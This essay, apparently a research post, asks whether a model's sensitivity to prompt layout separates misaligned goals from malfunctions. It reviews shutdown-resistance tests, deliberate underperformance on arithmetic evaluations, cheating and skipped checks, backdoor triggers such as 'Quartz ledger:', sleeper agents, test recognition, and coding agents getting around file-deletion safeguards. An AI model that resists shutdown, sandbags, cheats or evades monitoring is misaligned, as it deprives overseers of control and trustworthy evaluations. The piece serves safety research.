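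One of the investigators replied that the idea has two versions. In the narrow version, a model resists because shutdown would interrupt its current task. In the general version, training has given it a tendency to preserve itself whatever the task. The investigator thought that the narrow version and a habit of following instructions explained all the results, so the test provided no evidence for the general version.

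The critic answered that the narrow version is worrying enough. If a model concludes anew in every session that shutdown would get in its way, it will resist in many sessions without having any lasting goal. They then disagreed about how well people can control a model's goals in each session. The investigator was less worried if the model obeys a developer's plain-language instruction that human control comes first. The critic expected such instructions to prevent only the behavior they mention and leave other unwanted strategies in place.

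Both sides accept that the model took steps to finish an assigned task and that an explicit order stopped it. Neither "confusion" nor "a wish to survive" describes this behavior well. The effect of the clearer prompt is good evidence that following orders outweighed finishing the task in the models tested, but much weaker evidence about whether they had reasoned their way to resistance beforehand.

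Commenters also disagree about how ambiguous the earlier instructions were. Another commenter compared them to telling someone taking a math quiz to let go of the pen if anybody tries to take it. Few people would respond by hiding the pen. An investigator instead compared them to an escape room where a voice announces that picking up the key will end the game. A player might reasonably treat the announcement as part of the puzzle. Gemini's remarks about hidden challenges fit the escape room comparison better, but a model that mistakes a real shutdown for a game would still be dangerous.

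The first of those commenters proposed replacing the math task with a goal instilled by further training. If the model then resisted shutdown, conflicting instructions could not be the reason. The investigator expected stronger resistance in such a test.

Thorstad concludes that both sets of experiments support the claim that some models resist shutdown in some situations, but offer little support for the claim that future models would do so when their actions were about to cause a catastrophe. Thorstad's reasons are that the experiments used a single task in which nothing serious was at stake, and that most of the resistance after an explicit instruction came from Grok 4. The conclusion is fair, although the high rates of resistance without an instruction show that the behavior was not limited to Grok 4.

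### Failing a test on purpose

The second dispute is about sandbagging, where a model deliberately does badly on a test. Singh, Kroiz and colleagues, in *Why Did My Model Do That?*, gave models ten easy arithmetic questions. The prompt explained that the evaluators wanted to find out whether they could deploy the model or needed to keep training it. According to a documentation file, a score above 50% would stop deployment and trigger training to remove the model's knowledge of arithmetic.

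DeepSeek R1, an open-weight reasoning model, could answer nearly all the questions, but it scored 50% or less in 60.5% of runs. When the researchers reversed the rule so that low scores carried the penalty, it scored that low in only 1% of runs. R1 looked as if it was protecting itself, but its written reasoning contained many signs of confusion about what the user wanted. If the evaluators hoped to deploy the model and only a low score allowed deployment, the prompt may have seemed to request a low score.

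The researchers tried two edits that addressed this confusion without telling R1 to do its best. The first removed the sentence about deployment, lengthened the documentation, and added a comment that models should ignore the section on consequences. R1's underperformance rate fell to 6.5%. The second moved the consequences into a log of changes to the documentation, with a note that the policy still applied but that models were not supposed to see it during testing. The rate fell to 4.2%. The same edits reduced o3's rate from 31.6% to 0%.

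Singh and colleagues concluded that confusion about the user's intent explained nearly all of R1's underperformance. Their test is strong because it kept the stated payoffs the same. A high score would still have prevented deployment, so a model whose overriding goal was to be deployed should have continued to fail on purpose.

But a weaker wish to be deployed could have disappeared along with the confusion. The first edit told models to disregard the consequences, and the longer documentation made them less prominent. The second edit revealed that the developers did not want the consequences to influence the test. In both cases, an obedient model that preferred deployment would have had good reason to stop underperforming, just as an obedient model that wanted to finish its math problems had good reason to accept a clear shutdown order.

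A more direct clarification worked less well. The researchers added a sentence stating that the evaluation aimed to measure the model's maximum mathematical ability, but R1 still underperformed in 50 of 143 runs (34.9%). In one run, R1 repeated the new sentence, then wrote that it had to avoid being too good at arithmetic if it was to be deployed and that it would aim to get exactly five answers right.

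Singh and colleagues take this as a sign that the added sentence failed to change R1's interpretation. It could also mean that R1 understood the sentence but gave more weight to deployment. If researchers count an edit as a clarification only when the bad behavior stops, no result can be evidence against the explanation that the model was confused. They need a separate check of the model's understanding, such as pausing the test and asking it what score the user wants.

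### The objection about o3

In the comments, a researcher who co-wrote an earlier study using a similar test objected in detail to the o3 result. That study varied both the wording of the request and the consequence of a high score. When the consequence had nothing to do with the model's future, such as an update to a spreadsheet or a change in EU regulation, o3 did not significantly underperform under any of seven wordings. It often underperformed significantly when a high score would prevent deployment or trigger the removal of its knowledge.

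This happened even when the request contained no sentence about deployment, so confusion caused by that sentence cannot explain the accuracy gaps in those cases. A minimal request with the usual consequences produced a gap of 10.6 percentage points. With a request that apparently asked for maximum performance, the threat of removing knowledge produced a gap of 14.4 points by itself.

One of the investigators accepted that the new data rebutted an important part of their case and that the post had overstated its conclusion about o3. The post had already expressed less confidence about o3 than about R1, because o3's full reasoning was not available. The objector claimed only that *some* of o3's underperformance came from an interest in deployment. Both findings could be correct, since the two tests used different documentation and the edits may have suppressed an effect that appears under other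 wordings.

The objector's broader complaint was that researchers can nearly always find some combination of edits that makes misbehavior disappear. If a company caught a model underperforming in real use, the success of such edits would not be reassuring. The investigators replied that they had designed their edits to address one specific confusion, and had developed them on R1 before applying them unchanged to o3. That makes it unlikely that the edits worked on o3 through trial and error alone, but it doesn't rule this out for R1, where the investigators refined them.

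Varying the consequences is the more informative of the two methods because the request stays the same. But it doesn't show why the consequences matter to the model, which might want to be deployed or might guess that the test rewards whatever leads to deployment. OpenAI found that by the end of capabilities-focused training, models sometimes reasoned so elaborately about how they might be scored that it was hard to tell whether they thought they were in an alignment evaluation. Its examples include a version of this underperformance test.

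### When no single edit is enough

Singh and colleagues also studied a case that no single clarification could resolve. They asked Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model, to improve an email seeking investment in a company. The company's files included a legal review showing that its main client was using its product to monitor an ethnic minority in Myanmar. In 65% of runs, the model disclosed concerns about this in the email without being asked. It never did so when the researchers replaced the legal review with a harmless one.

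The researchers then removed possible reasons for disclosure one at a time. Changing the target of surveillance from people to vehicles, which removed most of the ethical problem, lowered the rate to 35%. Removing either the legal concerns or the risk to investors lowered it by only about 10 percentage points. The rate fell to about 3% only when several of these changes were combined.

Removing some reasons had little effect until others were gone. In the original test, moving the company from Myanmar to Sweden reduced disclosure only from 65% to 59%. After the researchers removed the ethical and legal concerns and a sentence about misleading investors, the same move reduced it from 19% to 3%. If the reasons had added up in the earlier choice model, the rate would have fallen only to about 15%. Apparently one good reason was often enough for Kimi to disclose, so removing another made little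 difference.

The threat to wipe Gemini had no visible effect while a stronger reason to comply was present. The threat could still have been a motive, because adding or removing a real motive can change nothing in one version of a test. An edit that eliminates a behavior may also have removed several motives at once.

How often Kimi disclosed the surveillance also depended on who received the email. It did so in 88% of emails to the company's board, 29% to a reporter and 11% to landlords. Singh and colleagues infer that it was partly trying to protect people with money at stake. Kimi's explanations were an unreliable guide to its motives. When it had to justify its edits, it cited investor protection and legal compliance more often than ethics, even though removing the ethical problem had the largest effect. When it had to rank its motives, it put human rights first. The written reasoning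 in the shutdown and arithmetic tests may also be unreliable.

Edits can also have unintended effects. In another of these experiments, Kimi K2 Thinking had to guess a secret number and could cheat by reading the file that contained it. Presenting the test as a casual game instead of a serious evaluation lowered the cheating rate from 76.8% to 56.5%. But the model also became more likely to treat the game as a puzzle with a hidden trick, which probably encouraged cheating. Lowering the stakes may therefore reduce cheating by more than the experiment measured.

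### The missing controls

*Lessons from a Chimp* (Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues, 2025) argues that research on scheming has repeated mistakes made in the 1960s and 1970s in attempts to teach language to apes. The psychologist Herb Terrace, who had hoped to converse with a chimpanzee called Nim, recorded Nim's sessions and found that the trainers had been unconsciously prompting the right signs. Summerfield and colleagues see a similar risk in elaborate stories that steer a model towards bad behavior. They also criticize scheming research for relying on striking anecdotes, lacking control conditions, and attributing intentions to a model when a simpler explanation would do.

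They say early shutdown experiments mostly showed models wavering between contradictory instructions. They suggest comparing these with a harmless conflict, in which a model is told to recommend one dessert but learns that another is better. If the model wavers just as much over desserts, the shutdown result is alarming because of its scenario rather than the model's behavior.

The dessert test would provide a useful baseline, but wavering does not fully explain the Palisade results. Resistance in about nine trials out of ten is a consistent choice of one instruction over the other, and some of the models took deliberate steps to get around the script. The warning about over-attribution also applies to calling a model confused, which is a claim about what the model understood and needs controls as much as a claim about scheming does.

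For the shutdown test, several simple changes would help to separate the explanations.

| Change to the test | Model is unsure which instruction comes first | Model wants to finish its task | Model wants to keep running |
|---|---|---|---|
| State that shutdown has priority | Resistance disappears | Resistance falls if orders outweigh the task | Resistance falls if orders outweigh survival |
| Ask for shutdown after the task | Complies | Complies | Resists unless orders outweigh survival |
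| Threaten to wipe the model while instructions are still vague | Little change | Little change | Resistance rises |
| Keep the words and change only the layout | Little change | Little change | Little change |

Researchers have relied most on the first change, but all three explanations can predict the same result. This change tests which reading of the instructions the model acts on and how much weight it gives a clear order. It does not test format brittleness, because a sentence that sets priorities or tells a model to ignore the consequences changes the content of the prompt.

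The last change would be to add the missing format control. As with payoffs, researchers could test the vague and clear instructions in several layouts, such as a paragraph, a list or a block of capitals. They would attribute a drop in resistance to the clearer meaning only if the clear instructions reduced resistance in every layout.

Palisade came closest to such a control by comparing the same instruction in the system prompt and in the user's message. Obedience differed consistently between the two. But the comparison changed more than the format, because an instruction in the system prompt normally comes from the developer and one in the user's message from the user.

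## Does brittleness separate misaligned optimization from malfunction?

The last step of the argument is that if a model has no stable goal, its failures are malfunctions. Suppose a coding agent deletes the code its company uses to monitor it. Engineers then give it the same task in a different layout, and it leaves the monitoring code alone. The agent may have misread the first version, but it could also have a harmful goal that is active only in some contexts, or that it acts on only when it sees a certain cue.

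*If we had a misalignment warning shot*, an Alignment Forum post on how to investigate such incidents, opens with an example of a similar deletion. The agent may have meant to escape oversight or may only have been trying to make the software faster.

### Four explanations of one deletion

The simplest goal-based explanation is that the agent wants to escape monitoring in every task. A second is that its goal is limited to coding, perhaps because training rewarded it for finishing coding tasks by any means. It would then remove obstacles when it works on code but have no such aim in conversation. A third is that the agent always has the goal but acts on it only when it detects a cue, such as a sign that nobody is testing it. Finally, the agent may have malfunctioned, for instance by mistaking the monitoring code for unused code.

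An agent might behave well in some contexts because its goal is bound to other contexts, or because it is waiting for a cue to act on a goal it already has. The first agent has nothing to hide while it behaves well, but the second might protect its goal until the cue appears, for example by resisting retraining.

| Explanation | Format change | Raised payoff | Blocked route | Repeated samples of one prompt |
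|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goal active everywhere | Action mostly persists | Action more frequent in every format | Agent tries another route | Similar outcome each time if the stakes are high |
| Context-bound goal | Action stops if the new format takes the agent out of the context | More frequent within the context only | Tries another route within the context | Consistent within the context |
| Goal shown only on a cue | Action stops if the new format removes the cue | More frequent when the cue is present | Tries another route when the cue is present | Consistent when the cue is present |
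| Malfunction | Action may stop, continue or give way to another error | Little systematic change | Agent usually stops or repeats the failed step | Erratic, or the same error every time |

If the goal is active everywhere, it would be surprising for a format change to stop the deletions, though it could still happen because a format bias can change a close decision. This result would not be surprising under any of the other three explanations.

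A better test is to block the agent's route and see whether it finds another. *If we had a misalignment warning shot* considers a simple filter that stops destructive commands until a user approves them. The filter should be enough to stop a confused agent, while an agent that intends to subvert oversight would look for a way around it. But some confused agents would also look for a way around it. For example, an agent that wrongly believes the monitoring code is a bug might try several ways of removing it to carry out the user's request. Finding another route is evidence that the agent is pursuing a goal, but that goal may be the task it was given rather than one of its own.

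### How a format can switch harm on

A backdoor is a hidden rule, trained into a model, that makes it misbehave when a particular trigger appears in the prompt. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026) describes a small model trained to answer questions such as "What is the capital of Peru?" correctly, even when the user suggests a wrong answer. Some of the training examples, however, begin with the phrase "Quartz ledger:" and have a target answer that agrees with the user. If the backdoor works, the model accepts almost every wrong suggestion that follows the phrase. Without the phrase, it still answers about 88% of questions correctly, so ordinary tests don't reveal the backdoor.

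The prefixed phrase changes this model's answers systematically, as whoever trained the model intended. Someone who saw its answers with and without the phrase, but did not know how it was trained, might call it brittle because the phrase appears meaningless.

In the best-known experiments of this kind, Sleeper Agents (2024), Hubinger and colleagues trained models to behave harmfully when a short string appeared in the prompt. *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) reports that the harmful behavior could persist through further supervised training, reinforcement learning and adversarial training, which uses prompts designed to provoke bad behavior. A format change that deleted the string would have stopped the harm without removing the rule that caused it.

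Hubinger and colleagues created their triggers on purpose, but models can also acquire them by accident. Dubiński and colleagues finetuned GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 on insecure code mixed with ordinary helpful answers, then asked them general questions, such as how to make a quick buck. Even when 90% of the training examples were insecure code, at most 0.4% of GPT-4o's answers and 2.1% of GPT-4.1's were misaligned. But when a system prompt told the models to fill in a template and format the answer as a Python string, the rates rose to 25.0% and 43.3%. With only 20% insecure code in training, the rates with that prompt were still 22.3% and 31.2%.

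The template changes more than the format, because it specifies a different form of output and contains the words "COMPLETE CODE HERE". But it doesn't change the question or give the model any reason to offer harmful advice. It merely resembles the prompts that were paired with insecure code in training.

A repair can also leave such a trigger in place. Dubiński and colleagues took a GPT-4o model trained only on insecure code and trained it further on 10,000 examples of helpful and harmless conversation. Its misaligned answers almost disappeared under the standard questions. With the Python template, the rate was 0.41%, about ten times the rate under the standard questions, and the misaligned answers were concentrated in two of the eight questions. The repair had mostly worked, but the standard test would have missed the misalignment that remained.

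Much more misaligned behavior can remain when the training is more realistic. Dubiński and colleagues describe 2025 work by MacDiarmid and colleagues on models that had learned to exploit flaws in their training tasks. Safety training eliminated misaligned behavior in chat-like tests, but up to 70% of it remained in some tests where the models acted as agents. A context-bound goal would produce this pattern, but the pattern alone does not establish that the models had one.

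### Does a trigger reveal a goal?

Harm that depends on a trigger need not serve any goal. One example is the finetuned Hitler-persona model, whose identity Graham and colleagues found so unstable. In its training data, all 90 questions whose answers matched Hitler's biography included an instruction to put the answer between a start marker and an end marker. Without this instruction, the model usually identified itself as ChatGPT and behaved normally. When Dubiński and colleagues included the instruction and asked models trained this way who they were, the models gave Hitler's name 31% of the time.

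The researchers then tried to suppress the persona with inoculation prompting. They added the system prompt "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character" to the training examples, so that the model could learn the strange answers as a response to that instruction. In nine of ten training runs, this largely suppressed the persona when there was no system prompt. But using the same sentence as the system prompt brought the persona back in nearly every answer. In some models, the opposite instruction, "Never adopt any unexpected characters", also brought it back.

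An agent that was waiting for permission to reveal its persona should not treat a ban as permission. The models more likely responded to words that the permission and the ban share, so the behavior looks like a learned association. Such an association can be dangerous even if the model is not competently pursuing a goal.

### Consistent failures without a goal

Ordinary training can create similar associations with layout. Developers usually assemble training data from many separate collections, each meant to teach a particular skill. In *Chunky Post-Training*, Murray, Qi and colleagues (2026) found that models also learn incidental features of these collections and base the kind of response they give on those features. When they asked Claude Haiku 4.5 whether 5+8=13, it answered that this was incorrect and that the correct answer was 5+8=13. It is hard to think of a goal this answer would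 serve.

Murray and colleagues traced such failures to their source in Tülu 3, an open model with published training data. In one of its mathematics collections, 23% of the questions contained LaTeX, a markup language for formulas, compared with 0.07% in the others. In that collection, 65% of the answers used a Python library for algebra, although the model could not run Python. When the researchers added LaTeX to questions from another test without changing their meaning, the model's use of the library rose by 50%, and its accuracy fell because it often invented the library's output.

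In another experiment, they put 1,500 logic questions into a layout that Tülu 3 had seen in data-extraction tasks, where the right response was usually a word or two. Its answers became 70% shorter and its performance dropped by 14%, while Qwen2-7B was barely affected. A learned association between the layout and short answers explains this more simply than sandbagging does. An observer who didn't know about the training data might still suspect sandbagging, because the model could solve more of the problems but stopped working through them.

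Malfunctions of this kind are often fairly regular. Murray and colleagues took prompts that had produced failures in several models, reworded each 20 times, and sampled 100 responses to every version. The average failure rate was typically tens of percent, only slightly lower than with the original wording. So a failure that recurs across samples and persists when the prompt is reworded may still be a malfunction.

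Malfunctions can also be confined to one subject, as a context-bound goal would be. *Aligned Data Can Induce Misalignment via Context Confusion* (2026) reports that finetuning four small models on well-behaved examples made them behave worse in the same subject area and mostly nowhere else. For example, Llama 3.2 3B gave misaligned responses in 31.2% of privacy tests after training on good privacy examples, compared with 13% after training on good safety examples. The paper attributes the effect to confusion about context, and nothing in the training rewarded a harmful aim.

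### When a layout looks like a test

A cue is especially important if a model can use it to recognize a test, because a model with a harmful goal could then behave well during evaluation and badly in real use. If engineers change a prompt and the harmful behavior stops, they may have fixed the model's misreading of the prompt, or they may have made the prompt look more like an evaluation. Researchers therefore try to measure evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested.

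Many of these studies use linear probes, usually trained on the internal activity that benchmark questions and ordinary user requests produce in a model. But the two kinds of prompt also differ in format, since benchmark questions tend to have rigid layouts, such as lists of options, while user requests are conversational.

In *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?*, Devbunova (2026) separated prompt format from context in a study of Llama 3.1 8B. Devbunova had a language model rewrite real user requests in benchmark format while preserving what the user wanted, and added conversational prompts from a test of dialogue skills to cover all four combinations of format and context.

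| Prompts that the probe called "evaluation" | Probe trained on the usual two groups | Probe trained on all four groups |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluation, benchmark format | 98.8% | 98.5% |
| Evaluation, conversational format | 0% | 100% |
| Real use, conversational format | 0% | 0% |
| Real use, benchmark format | 94.5% | 7.2% |

The usual probe had learned to recognize benchmark format. It classified almost all the reformatted user requests as evaluations, but none of the conversational tests. Rewriting the user requests in an academic tone had almost no effect, so the probe was responding to structure, not formality.

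The second probe's success suggests that the model's activity contains information about context as well as format. But Devbunova tested that probe on new prompts from the same four groups, and all the conversational "evaluation" prompts came from a single dialogue dataset, so the probe may partly have learned to recognize that dataset. The experiment also covers only one small model. Devbunova does not claim that models lack evaluation awareness.

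A larger follow-up, *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (Nayan, Sampath Kumar et al., 2026), found the same confusion in what models say. It asked 37 open-weight models to classify conversations as evaluation or real use, and scored them by AUROC, the chance that a model rates a random evaluation as more test-like than a random real conversation. Guessing gives 0.5. The best model scored 0.714, compared with 0.819 for people. On Devbunova's prompts, the best score was 0.622, and Gemma 2 9B fell from 0.676 to 0.508. Much of the models' apparent awareness was recognition of benchmark layouts.

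Nayan and colleagues also report that an internal signal persists when the models' answers fail. Adding instructions around a set of test prompts reduced the accuracy of Gemma 2 9B's classifications from 57.5% to as low as 33.8%, but a probe trained only on the original prompts still scored at least 0.98. The probe's score may be weaker evidence of real awareness than it seems. Noël (2026), in *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt*, found that surface features alone largely separate the two classes in the same collection, and the added instructions would leave most of those features in place.

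Noël also showed how much a probe's results depend on the prompts used to build it. Across four sizes of Qwen2.5, the correlation between model size and measured test awareness was +0.94 with one set of prompts and −0.82 after Noël changed only the wording that presented a prompt as real use. Differences between the models accounted for 0.8% of the variation in scores. A researcher could therefore conclude that test awareness rises or falls with model size, depending on a choice of prompts that papers seldom discuss.

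Layout seems to become less important as models grow. Singh and Chaudhary (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness Shifts from Format to Context with Model Scale*, asked six small models whether prompts were evaluations and why. In models with under 5 billion parameters, more than 90% of the stated reasons were superficial features, such as multiple-choice layout or made-up names. In models with about 12 billion, the share was about 60%, and most of the other reasons were memories of known benchmarks or inferences about the purpose of the prompt. The stated reasons may not be the real ones, however, and the question told the models to consider whether they were in a test.

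Recognizing a test does not always make a model behave better, either. When Nayan and colleagues told 35 models that a grader would assess the response, compliance with harmful requests fell from 18.0% to 13.2% on average. Telling them that the situation was real lowered it to 12.2%, although a model that behaves well only under evaluation should have become *more* willing to comply. The researchers also altered the internal activity of Llama 3.1 8B. Pushing it towards "evaluation" made the model more likely to comply, and pushing it towards "deployment" made it less likely. *If we had a misalignment warning shot* describes Gemini models that recognized a test for a particular bad action and then deliberately took it.

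Format sensitivity and strategic behavior can be mistaken for each other. A model that has learned to answer cautiously whenever a prompt contains a list of options will look as if it behaves well only in tests, because tests often contain such lists. A model optimizing to avoid detection will also change its behavior when the layout changes, if the layout is its best clue that it is being tested.

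Testing format and context together, as Devbunova did, can identify a model that recognizes tests from their content, but it cannot distinguish a strategic model that relies on layout from one that responds to layout out of harmless habit. Researchers also cannot rely on a model to disclose that it has recognized a test. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) describes a model trained to infer from cues in the prompt that it is being evaluated and to leave that inference out of its written reasoning.

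### An example with probabilities

Bayes' rule shows how much a format result should change an investigator's mind. It multiplies the initial probability of each explanation by the probability of the result under that explanation, then rescales the products to sum to one:

$$P(H_i\mid E)=\frac{P(H_i)\,P(E\mid H_i)}{\sum_j P(H_j)\,P(E\mid H_j)}$$

Here $H_i$ is one of the four explanations and $E$ is the result of a test. The numbers in this example are invented. The investigator first gives malfunction a probability of 0.5 and divides the rest among the three kinds of goal. A format change then stops the agent from deleting the monitoring code. In a second test, raising the payoff for deletion increases deletions in every format where they occur.

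| Explanation | Initial probability | Chance that a format change stops the deletions | Probability after the format test | Chance that payoffs increase the deletions | Probability after both tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goal active everywhere | 0.20 | 0.1 | 0.05 | 0.8 | 0.12 |
| Context-bound goal | 0.20 | 0.5 | 0.24 | 0.6 | 0.44 |
| Goal shown only on a cue | 0.10 | 0.5 | 0.12 | 0.7 | 0.26 |
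| Malfunction | 0.50 | 0.5 | 0.60 | 0.1 | 0.18 |

For malfunction, the first product is 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. The four products sum to 0.42, and 0.25 divided by 0.42 is 0.60. (The rounded probabilities after the format test sum to slightly more than one.)

The format test counts strongly against a goal that is active everywhere, lowering its probability from 0.20 to 0.05. The test does not separate malfunction from a context-bound goal or a goal shown only on a cue, because the result was equally likely under all three. Malfunction becomes more likely only because it takes a share of the probability that the first explanation lost. It remains 2.5 times as likely as a context-bound goal, and its probability relative to a goal shown only on a cue is also unchanged.

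The payoff test separates malfunction from the three explanations that involve a goal. The probability of malfunction drops from 0.60 to 0.18, while the combined probability of the other three rises from 0.40 to 0.82. The test does little to distinguish a context-bound goal from one triggered by a cue.

These conclusions depend on the assumed numbers. If a format change stops 80% of malfunctions but only 40% of the deletions caused by a context-bound or cue-dependent goal, brittleness becomes real evidence of malfunction, and the probability of malfunction rises to 0.74 after the first test. Some malfunctions are probably that fragile, but those that Murray and colleagues found mostly survived rewording, so no single figure applies to all malfunctions.

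The payoff figure for malfunction matters even more. If a malfunctioning agent had a 0.3 chance of producing the second result instead of 0.1, the final probability of malfunction would be 0.40, making it again the most likely explanation. This could happen if the words describing the payoff affected the agent for unrelated reasons. An investigator who initially gave malfunction a probability of 0.8, and divided the rest among the other explanations in the same proportions as before, would end with a probability of 0.47 for malfunction. The calculation also assumes that, under each explanation, the result of the first test does not affect the chances of the second.

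### A test of motive in practice

*If we had a misalignment warning shot* describes an investigation that varied something like a payoff. Kimi K2 Thinking had to add an automatic check for type errors to a software library and then commit a small file. The library already had many such errors, so the check blocked the commit. In 13% of runs, the model violated its instructions by committing the file without fixing all the errors. In its reasoning, it often mentioned how much work it would take to fix them.

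The model took the shortcut less often as the researchers reduced the number of errors, and the rate fell smoothly, as expected if it was avoiding effort. It also never advised someone else in the same position to leave the errors alone, which it should sometimes have done if it had misunderstood the task. Together these results make a simple misreading unlikely.

The experiments don't show that the model knew its developers would object. When given the chance to choose a narrow review that would miss the shortcut, the model was no more likely to do so after cheating. It may have had nothing to hide, or it may have suspected a test or not seen how the narrow review would help. *Model Incrimination*, which reports the same tendency to avoid effort, relies on agreement between independent experiments because researchers can't directly check a model's motive. Singh and colleagues likewise warn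 that a single piece of evidence rarely settles whether a model was confused or misaligned.

### What each diagnosis means for repair

If the deletion was a malfunction, engineers can look for the feature of the prompt that caused it and correct the training data. For example, Tülu 3 learned from about 250 examples to reject false claims about who invented something, but it also rejected true claims in the same format. Murray and colleagues reduced this error by removing those examples or by adding others in which the claim was true, and the model still rejected over 90% of the false claims. Until engineers have a fix, a clearer prompt layout and a filter on destructive commands may be enough.

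A goal that is active everywhere is harder to remove but easier to find, because almost any realistic test should reveal it. Developers can then at least see whether retraining has worked. If the goal is active only in a particular context, they have to test and retrain the model in that context. Training on ordinary conversation could leave the model's behavior as an agent in a code repository largely unchanged, as it did in some of MacDiarmid and colleagues' tests.

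Mistaking a misaligned goal for a malfunction is most dangerous when the model shows the goal only on a cue. Changing a prompt's layout may remove the cue from that prompt but leave the goal intact, so the model could still act on it when another prompt contains the cue. Developers can rarely list every possible cue, so in addition to testing they need the monitoring and access controls that Shah and colleagues recommend for misaligned models.

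Engineers often have to act before they know which diagnosis is right. In the example, the three kinds of goal still had a combined probability of 0.40 after the format test, so changing the layout and ending the investigation would be reckless. It would be better to keep the original prompt for further tests and require approval for deletions in the meantime, which helps under all four explanations.

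A malfunction can do as much damage as a misaligned goal, because the damage depends on what the agent does and what it has access to. In *Scheming in the wild*, Shaffer Shane, Mylius and Hobbs (2026) searched more than 183,000 transcripts that users had posted on X and identified 698 scheming-related incidents, some of which caused real harm. In some, coding agents got around safeguards against deleting files, and users lost important files. A posted transcript usually shows a single run with a single prompt, so it can't show how the agent would have behaved under another format or payoff.

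*When Benign Inputs Lead to Severe Harms* (2026) studies agents that operate computers and cause harm in response to ordinary requests. It excludes cases where the agent's reasoning shows a mistake, because it aims to find problems that greater capability will not solve. The exclusion is sensible for that aim, but the excluded mistakes can be just as harmful.

Format can also cause malfunctions on a large scale, since every copy of a model has the same weakness. Suppose a company's agents perform a million tasks a day, 5% of the tasks use a layout that confuses them, and the agents delete a needed file in 2% of those. They would delete 1,000 needed files a day without any of them pursuing a harmful goal. Unlike a schemer, a malfunctioning agent will not wait until nobody is watching, so engineers should find the problem sooner, but they may not be able to recover the files.
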